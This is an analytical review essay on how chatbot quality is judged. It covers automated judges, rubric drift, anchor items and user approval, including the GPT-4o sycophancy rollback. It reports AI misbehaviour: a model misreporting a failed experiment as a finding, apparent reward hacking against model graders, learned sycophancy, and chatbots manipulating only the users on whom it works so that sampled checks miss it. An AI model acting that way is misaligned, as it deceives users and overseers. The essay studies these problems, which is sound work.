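For live feedback, the most important disagreement is about users' complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi, who graded their results with a reward model, found that the content of these complaints didn't help a model with longer questions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend argue that complaints do help, and that automated grading doesn't detect the benefit.

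They used two sets of flawed answers. For the first, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult prompts, mainly about code, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert mistakes. It made four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different kind of mistake, for a total of 2,000. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. For each mistake, it also wrote a short, casual complaint saying how to fix it. People checked 64 of the flawed answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

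The second set came from 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to remove complaints that wouldn't apply to other users, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This removed about half.

Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised each answer, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the complaint and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate request without the complaint, it chose the better of the two revisions.

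| | Inserted mistakes, large model | Inserted mistakes, small model | Real complaints, large model | Real complaints, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with feedback | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback | 27% | 51% | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 38% | 34% | 55% | 52% |
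| Cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem | 205 | 574 | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred that revision in those cases | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

Feedback raised the rate of fixed problems in all four columns, but the judge preferred the revisions made without feedback in three of them. (For the small model's inserted mistakes, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% fixed, slightly different from its tables.) The models fixed about 3 to 10 percentage points more of the inserted mistakes when told only that something was wrong, so even a complaint as vague as "Nope" can help.

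The judge can be right to prefer the revision made without feedback if both revisions fixed the problem and that one is better written. The last row of the table excludes those cases. When only one revision fixed the problem in a real conversation, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model, and the unfixed one 63% of the time. For the small model, it chose the fixed revision 54% of the time. A team that relied on this judge to decide whether user feedback was worth using would probably decide that it wasn't.

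Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback was right. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right revision 88% of the time on questions where it had been able to fix the mistake unaided, and 72% of the time where it had needed feedback. This would also explain why the judge did so well on the small model's inserted mistakes, since problems that were too hard for Qwen3-8B were often easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

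The judge's preference for polished writing probably matters too. Revisions made with feedback more often changed facts, logic or completeness, while those made without it more often changed tone and formatting. Another result supports this explanation. When the judge compared an original answer with a version that was almost identical apart from an inserted mistake, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. So it could usually detect a mistake when little else differed, but seems to have missed mistakes when the replies also differed in style.

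The 34% and 54% are only as reliable as the decisions about which revisions counted as fixed, and those were also made by a model. When human annotators checked samples of its decisions, they agreed with it well on inserted mistakes (kappa 0.81) but much less on real conversations (kappa 0.24). One reason is that real users often complain that something is wrong without saying what would be right. Users can also be mistaken, and a revision that follows a mistaken complaint would count as fixed even if it made the answer worse. In such cases the judge would be right to prefer the other revision.

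The 55% for the large model's inserted mistakes is therefore the more reliable figure, and it still means that the judge failed to choose the corrected answer in nearly half the cases. Nobody knows whether people would have done better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had annotators compare the revisions, but the answers were too long and the subjects too varied for the annotators to do it reliably.

Giving the judge more information may be part of the remedy. When shown the complaint, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well with people about which inserted mistakes were gone. A developer who grades logged conversations can show the judge what the user said next, which is roughly how Peng and colleagues turned ChatGPT logs into training data. That doesn't work for a reply no user has seen.

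### Agreement among judges

Developers often use a panel of automated judges from several companies, hoping that their quirks will cancel out. If the judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and developers may be tempted to rewrite the disputed parts until the judges agree. Han and Kim tested whether this also makes the judges agree more with people.

Their panel consisted of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It graded news summaries, medical replies from HealthBench and casual chat about set topics, all of which people had already graded. The researchers first had each judge mark every small criterion as passed or failed on a trial set, then ranked the criteria by how often pairs of judges disagreed. Claude Opus 5.5, which never saw any human grades, rewrote the most disputed criteria using the judges' explanations and, where possible, examples of a clear pass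 and a clear fail. For comparison, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other criteria left it at 0.572. But rewriting the disputed criteria brought the judges no closer to the three human experts. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' was 0.50 before and 0.49 after. At that level, the judges and the experts put roughly three out of four pairs of summaries in the same order.

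Neither conversation dataset showed a clear gain of either kind. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the graded cases, so even a useful change would have been hard to detect. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after Claude rewrote the undisputed criteria than after it rewrote the disputed ones, though chance could explain the differences.

Han and Kim have a plausible explanation. A vague criterion can have several reasonable readings, and rewriting it narrows it to one. The judges then agree because they share that reading, but the process doesn't show whether the human graders had it in mind. In the necklace question, for example, judges might disagree about whether a 53-word reply is "complete". If a rewrite defined completeness as listing the main factors to consider, the judges would agree that the short reply fails, but someone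 standing at a shop counter would still prefer it. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then asking people or checking the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

The experiment used one editor and one round of changes, so it doesn't rule out a benefit to human agreement, especially a small one. The editor was a Claude model, like three of the five judges, which may have made it easier for them to interpret its wording the same way. The three Claude judges already agreed with each other more than the three small judges from different companies did. The Claude judges also differed in size, so the company may not be the reason, but developers should be careful about treating several models from one company as independent judges.

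### Hand grading of newer models

A judge can also become less accurate as the models it grades improve. The clearest measurement comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which tests AIs on freelance projects such as architectural plans and advertisements. People decide whether each AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The center built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files, and tuned it on four older models until it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had.

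The judge then accepted far too much work from two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It would therefore have been reasonable to use it to check whether a new model was better than an old one, but not to decide whether either was good enough for clients. Statistical methods can correct a judge's average error with a sample of human labels, but this example suggests the sample has to include labels for the new model.

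The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's limitations, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues do. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom. It produced a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which current AI models do badly. Similarly, a chat reply may include a broken link or a spreadsheet formula that fails, and a judge that only reads the text won't detect either problem.

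More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that grades by hand how well models do its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October, with 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and research planning. Six models each attempted every task once. The score was the share of rubric items the work met, and a human employee would be expected to meet them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%.

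One of the failures shows why hand grading is useful. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. The write-up could easily convince a judge that didn't check how the experiment was run.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many automated benchmarks into one score, but hand grading in November separated them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Both models also rated their own output above better human work, so they would probably have graded these tasks generously.

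These are work tasks, and a model that is bad at planning research may still be pleasant and useful to talk to. The index also differs from a model judge, because many of its benchmarks have answers a program can check. The result shows that two models can look equal on tasks that are easy to grade and differ a good deal on tasks that aren't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, and that this often differs from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it describes what reward hacking against a model judge would look like.

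### Human labels are noisy too

Supporters of automated judges can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the human labels are unreliable too. Han and Kim acknowledge this about their own data. On HealthBench, their five judges had an alpha of 0.375, while the physicians' verdicts had a kappa of roughly 0.36. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that the models disagree with each other about as much as the doctors do.

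Noisy labels make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a criterion has a correct answer, a typical rater finds it 85% of the time, and a judge finds it 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same verdict when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

The judge appears to be wrong 22% of the time, although its real error rate is 10%. Two such raters would agree only 74.5% of the time. A fair test therefore compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, these two rates differed by only about five percentage points, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI still says its automated grader can't fully replace experts.

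The calculation is misleading if the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. If both favour long, confident replies, they will both overrate bad replies of that kind, and their agreement will make the judge look better than it is. In that case, the agreement figure, whether high or low, is weak evidence of the judge's quality.

Noise in human labels also explains random disagreement better than disagreement in one direction. If people had made careless mistakes about which freelance projects to accept, some would have favoured the newer models and others would have counted against them, so such mistakes don't easily explain why the judge accepted more than twice as much work from both models than people did. Noisy labels also don't explain the judge's trouble with inserted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer before anyone graded it.

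## Can the criteria be fixed before grading begins?

The usual rule in measurement is to settle the criteria first. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to define a concept before building anything to measure it. Under the guidelines in *LLJ Cards* (2026), people who use model judges should write down the concept, the criteria that stand for it and, if any criteria are new, how they validated them. Essay marking in schools can work this way too. The graders described in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) get a six-point scale and anchor papers, which are real student essays that a committee picked to illustrate the scores. If graders could change the standard as they went, a higher score might not mean a better essay.

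Others think people don't know what they want from a chatbot until they have read some replies. Someone who defines a good answer to the necklace question in advance might write "covers budget, occasion and the recipient's taste", then read the 53-word reply and prefer it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes several tools for checking model judges because they make users state their criteria at the start, although in practice people work them out by reading outputs.

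### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

The main evidence for this second view comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes/no criteria. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, and chooses whether code or a model judge will test each one. GPT-4 then writes candidate checks for each criterion.

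While those checks run, the developer gives individual outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion, so a check that fails such an output moves down the ranking. At the end, EvalGen keeps the best-ranked check for each criterion and shows the developer how well the whole set matches the grades. It uses two numbers. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check catches, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one check wrongly fails. EvalGen combines them like this:

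alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that chooses criteria without human help and also chooses the checks. One task was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. The other was to extract information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. Two of the researchers graded every output to provide the answer key. SPADE got all of those grades, and EvalGen got 16 per task.

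| | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 73% | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| False failure rate | 39% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% | 48% | 48% |

On the product task, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE caught 24. Some of SPADE's checks were naive, such as a program that looked for phrases like "never order". But EvalGen also wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. On the medical task it did no better than SPADE, and both missed two-thirds of the bad outputs.

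The researchers wrote EvalGen's criteria themselves for this test, and the criteria closely match the faults they reported in the outputs, such as negative reviews and excessive length. If they chose the criteria after reading the outputs, the result supports reading outputs before setting criteria, but it is weaker evidence of how a developer who hadn't read them would do.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The model's task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Six participants started from GPT-4's suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before seeing any suggestions.

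Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they came across kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns. At first they gave a thumbs-down to any output that included something else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted the criterion to mean that most of the items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes what the criteria are or mean.

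A sixth participant noticed that some outputs included "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and wondered whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave some outputs a thumbs-down just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way makes the labels look more reliable, but they reflect what the person thinks less accurately.

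The paper concludes that people can't completely determine their criteria before they judge outputs. That is too strong for a study of nine people in one short session, where the task was extracting names from tweets. There was no conversation to judge, and most participants were revising criteria they had just read, written by GPT-4. People who had spent a week writing their own criteria might have changed them less. Of the two participants who started by grading outputs, one still changed criteria later.

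It is also unclear whether the criteria would have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced, and new outputs would presumably prompt new changes. They compare this to the law, where judges keep refining a standard as cases arrive. But when experts wrote rubrics for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the wording typically stabilised after two or three rounds of review. Those rubrics covered questions about office documents, where there is usually something to check an answer against, so a rubric for judging how well a chatbot comforts someone would probably take longer.

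The proper-noun example can also be read in two ways, and the grades would look the same under both. The participants may have realised that an occasional common noun didn't bother them, which would make the new criterion more accurate. Or they may have lowered the original standard because they saw that the model couldn't meet it.

### Revising criteria for chatbots

Studies of chatbots have found similar changes. Lin and colleagues revised their rubric for human-like conversation by comparing a model judge's scores with those of three experts. In one test conversation, a user rejected the chatbot's attempts to engage over five rounds, and the chatbot finally promised to be quiet and just keep the user company. The experts gave this reply the middle of three scores, but the judge gave it the top one. Under the rubric's criterion for length, the judge had checked whether the content was relevant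 to the topic. The researchers changed this to whether the user had requested the content, and the judge's score then matched the experts'. The scores also matched on a similar conversation that the researchers wrote as a test. The experts' scores were consistent with the new criterion, although none of them had stated it.

Over ten rounds of such changes, the judge's agreement with the experts on quality rose from 65.4% to 86.6%. Lin and colleagues measured that gain on the same 50 conversations they had used to find the mistakes, so some of it may come from fitting the rubric to those cases. On conversations it hadn't seen, the judge matched the experts' choice between two replies, including ties, 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods. Both tests left out every reply on which the experts disagreed, about half of the total in the second test. The revised rubric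 is therefore good at recovering standards that experts share, but there is little evidence about how it performs where they disagree.

Reading outputs can also influence people's criteria in ways that have little to do with what they need. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts, ordinary users and language models wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs. The three groups' criteria became more alike after they saw the outputs, often because they all described features of those outputs. Experts who had first asked for instructional or clinical precision added encouragement and positive support after reading replies that offered it. The replies may have reminded them of something important, or they may just have liked what they read. Participants did add some criteria for missing information, but people generally notice a kind sentence more easily than missing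 advice about unemployment benefit.

Practice can make people more familiar with the criteria without necessarily making their judgments more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. By the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to trust an answer with many references, whether or not the sources were authentic or relevant.

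The teaching experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* changed their criteria only slightly. The study attributes this to the 90-minute workshops and to the experts being unable to see straight away how a change in wording would affect the model judge's scores. One expert asked for a way to try out changes live. The small edits therefore don't necessarily mean that the first draft was nearly right.

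### Rating the same idea twice

If people's standards change, a chatbot's score can rise without the chatbot improving. The most careful test of whether standards change used research ideas instead of conversations. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas in their own field, then seven more, typically about three weeks later. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one came from a recent paper by other scientists. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that any idea would be repeated.

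Their two ratings of the unchanged idea had a reliability of 0.59 (intraclass correlation). At that reliability, one person's rating on the 0 to 10 scale would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person had changed their mind.

Between the rounds, the team used the first ratings to tune the evaluator that chose which AI ideas to show. The ideas it chose for the second round scored 0.29 points higher on average than the first set. Many studies would have reported this as an improvement. But the rating of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points, so the corrected gain was:

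0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning disappeared once they accounted for drift, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The 0.44-point rise in the unchanged idea's rating wasn't statistically significant, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 1.01, so it may have been chance. The corrected gain could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.45, a range that includes the uncorrected gain of 0.29. The correction may also have been too large. If people rated the unchanged idea higher because it seemed familiar, that effect wouldn't apply to AI ideas they hadn't seen before. Among AI ideas that appeared in only one round, the gain was 0.57 before correction and 0.12 after it, which again could be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that tuning failed, but the repeated idea was the only reason to doubt that it worked.

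The researchers' priorities changed much less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, contributed to the overall rating, and found no significant change between rounds. If the same is true of chatbots, a team might be able to fix which qualities matter long before it can fix what earns a 7. That is far from certain, because judging a research proposal is quite different from judging a chat, and all the participants came from one university.

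### Four reasons for a changed score

Suppose a chatbot's average rating rises from 3.4 to 3.7 although its replies haven't changed. This could have several causes, each with a different remedy. The graders may have learned what they wanted from a reply, or answered differently by chance. The team may have hired new graders, or the company may have changed its policy on what a good reply is.

If the cause is learning, the team wrote its criteria too early. It should first have people grade a few dozen varied conversations and explain their verdicts, then write the criteria from those explanations. It should measure the chatbot on a fresh set, because the criteria will fit the conversations they came from. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers had configured, revised its rubric after people and a model judge had scored a sample. Agreement between the people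 and the model judge rose from a weighted kappa of 0.81 to 0.88. The study then froze the rubric and applied it to the full set of logs.

Judgements of conversation vary by chance more than one might expect. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be chance. Standards are unlikely to change much in three days, so most of the changed choices were probably due to inconsistency. *AttuneBench* (2026) has only one such case, a participant who tried weeks later to reproduce their own judgements of one conversation and matched 60% of their original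 choices between replies. The same person had matched 64% when predicting other people's choices.

To tell a real change in raters' standards from chance, a team can mix in anchor items, old conversations that raters grade again without seeing their earlier verdicts. The direction of the changes matters more than the number. Suppose raters regrade 100 anchors and change 23 verdicts. If 12 go from pass to fail and 11 from fail to pass, the raters are inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 20 go from fail to pass and only 3 the other way, they have almost certainly become more lenient, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 2,000 tries.

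Anchors also work for model judges, which can change when a provider updates the model without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore items from a fixed set that people have already labelled. A worse chatbot can't affect the scores of these old items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

Each time the team tests that gap for significance, it risks another false alarm. In Li's experiments, testing after every new score raised an alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. An alternative is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, item after item, that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks. Raising the alarm at $20 therefore keeps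 the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. With several criteria, the threshold has to be higher.

This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave a judge of chatbot replies stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs. But human labels also become dated. A judge can still match last year's labels perfectly after people's preferences have changed, and the only way to find out is to have people grade the anchors again.

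New raters can change the average even if they agree with the old ones about which conversations are better. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's recruited evaluators gave lower ratings than users in general, although the two groups' scores were closely correlated. Raters in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) agreed more about the order of conversations than about exact scores. A team that changes its raters should have both groups grade the same anchors during the handover. If the new group scores them 0.4 points lower, the team can discount roughly that much of any later fall. It should also record who graded each conversation so that it can still make this adjustment a year later.

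A policy change is the only one of the four that the developer intends. Suppose a company decides that advice to someone who has lost their job must mention unemployment benefit. A reply that passed on Monday will fail on Tuesday, and it should. To keep the scores interpretable, the company gives each version of the rubric a number, notes what changed and why, and regrades old conversations under the new version. An invented example shows why regrading matters:

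| Share of conversations that pass | Rubric version 1 | Rubric version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 80% | 84% |
| New chatbot | 82% | 86% |

A team that graded each chatbot only under the rubric in use at the time would see a rise from 80% to 86%. The new chatbot scores only two points higher when both are graded under the same version, and the other four points come from the change in rubric. With 500 conversations for each chatbot, the two-point difference would be within the margin of error of about four points.

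Published comparisons of rubric versions are rare, and the versions often differ in several ways at once. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work, reports that agreement between judges rose by 0.15 on the kappa scale from version 1.1 of its rubric to version 1.2. But a language model wrote the first version and experts wrote the second, which also had half as many criteria and clearer boundaries between scores. Any of these changes could explain the rise. Lin and colleagues number their rubrics and sets of test conversations together, but they leave a fixed set of anchors to future work. Until they have one, scores from different versions will be hard to compare.

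### Whether a movable rubric excuses failure

The main objection to letting developers change the rubric is that they will change it in their own favour. If "all proper nouns" becomes "most proper nouns", some failures turn into passes without any improvement in the product. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes a milder example. The developers were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and the technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, perhaps it wasn't important and they would try another. Looking for criteria that separate two models is reasonable, but a team that keeps looking can easily stop at one where its own model wins. A criterion that every model meets today is also worth keeping, since a later version may fail it.

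Fixing the rubric before grading doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. A fixed rubric can also miss failures that nobody foresaw. If the rubric for job-loss advice never mentioned unemployment benefit, a chatbot could score perfectly for years while leaving people without money they were entitled to. If developers change the rubric openly, critics can at least examine the change.

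Still, the objection is a good reason to limit when and how teams change the rubric. The simplest rule is to revise it as much as necessary on practice conversations, then freeze it before the actual comparison of chatbots. If a fault turns up during the comparison, the team can report results under both the old and new wording. The change hardly matters if the new chatbot wins under both, but if it wins only under the new wording, readers can see that the result depends on the change and judge the reasons for it.

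Teams can also keep a collection of serious failures that every new rubric has to catch. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education, revised the rubrics its model judges use. MagicSchool tested each judge before and after the revision, measuring how often it raised an alarm on a fixed benchmark and how many failures it caught in a fixed pool of egregious ones. A rubric that reduced false alarms by ignoring real problems would do badly on the second test. MagicSchool also replaced its single judge with a panel, so the results don't show how much the new rubrics achieved on their own.

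Lin and colleagues set aside the conversation that prompted an edit and keep the edit only if it resolves other disagreements of the same kind. They also limit the rubric's length, so each addition requires a deletion. These rules make it harder to change the rubric just to excuse a single case, but they rely on the experts' scores being right. In *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a model revises the criteria without any new human grades. Such systems are subject to Han and Kim's warning that judges may come to agree with each other without agreeing more with people.

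No procedure can decide whether a change to a criterion is justified, but it helps to ask whether the team could defend the change without mentioning the chatbot's score. Loosening "all proper nouns" to "most proper nouns" is reasonable if the people reading the output don't mind the occasional common noun. If the only argument for the change is that the chatbot fails the stricter criterion, the team should keep that criterion and record the failure.

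## Does user approval show that a conversation was good?

A user can be pleased when a conversation ends, be better off because of it, or be glad of it a month later, and one doesn't guarantee the others. A team that can't settle its criteria for quality therefore can't fully replace them by counting pleased users. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help with a furious message to their sister. A reply that makes the insults harsher may please them at once. Whether it helps depends on what they wanted from her, and whether they are glad later depends partly on how she answers. If they press thumbs-up before sending the message, they can only be reporting that they were pleased.

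### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

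The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. For the feedback change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, the ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

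OpenAI called this an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the problem, but this is unproven, and other changes may have contributed too.

Before release, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, including those for behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these concerns and released the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

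The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. They relied partly on thumbs ratings, and training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well. Meta's A/B test caught the faulty twelfth version of its character chatbot because people used it less, but users who tried the new GPT-4o apparently enjoyed it.

The testers, by contrast, were judging whether the model followed OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy. But testers may feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on how often that happens, so it is less clear than it seems in hindsight that OpenAI should have listened to them. Users also deserve some credit, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem.

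### How approval teaches a chatbot to flatter

People tend to like replies that agree with them. A reward model trained on their ratings learns to score agreement higher, and training a chatbot on those scores makes it agree more often. According to Jason Lee's 2026 account on the Korean site Prism Agenda, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper led by Anthropic researchers, found evidence for the first two steps: both people and reward models tended to choose answers that matched the user's opinion, and they sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one. University of Michigan researchers also found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026).

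In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users and found that some learned manipulative ways of earning approval. The chatbots could also learn to use manipulation only with the users on whom it worked, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations might see nothing wrong. Simulated users are much simpler than people, so the experiment was better evidence that chatbots could learn to manipulate users than of how often they would.

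A small increase in the weight on approval can be enough to change which reply wins. In this invented example, a chatbot can answer a business idea frankly or with flattery:

| | Score from the main reward | Score from users' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval has a weight of 0.3 and the main reward has 0.7, the frank reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the frank reply scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. Training would then favour flattery, although the main reward still gives the frank reply the same lead as before. The ranking could also reverse without any change in the weights, for instance if memory made the flattery more personal and raised its approval score. This is one way that several changes which look harmless alone could cause trouble together.

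### Conversations that people rate well and may regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could undermine people's control over their own lives. They call people disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for harm, such as when a user repeatedly asks Claude who is right in a quarrel and accepts the answer.

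They sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives these rates in its own summary:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
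|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | about 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

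The model judge's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The rates are good enough to show that severe cases are rare and concentrated in personal subjects, but the exact figures are less reliable.

The researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall.

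These ratings don't show that users prefer being misled. Someone who already trusts Claude may hand over more decisions and also give better ratings. The pattern held across subjects, so the difference in ratings isn't just a result of people rating relationship advice more kindly than help with code. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and the user may have been thanking Claude for some other part of it. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated an answer that held back, because there was no comparison reply.

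Moderate cases also far outnumber severe ones in the main sample, by about 50 to 1 for actions. If the rated conversations are similar, the result for actions mostly reflects people who often ask what they should do, few of whom will have handed over control of their lives. Some may have received good advice. Still, the finding counts strongly against using thumbs ratings to detect this behaviour. If users had noticed and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower than usual, but they were higher.

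The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In the main sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) showed signs that people had adopted false beliefs. In 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), people seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned and wrote things like "it wasn't me." These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

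Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments had a much lower share of thumbs-up than usual. The researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give poor ratings, so this result is weak evidence that approval falls once people see the consequences. The result for false beliefs is more informative. People who seemed to have adopted them still gave better ratings than usual, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

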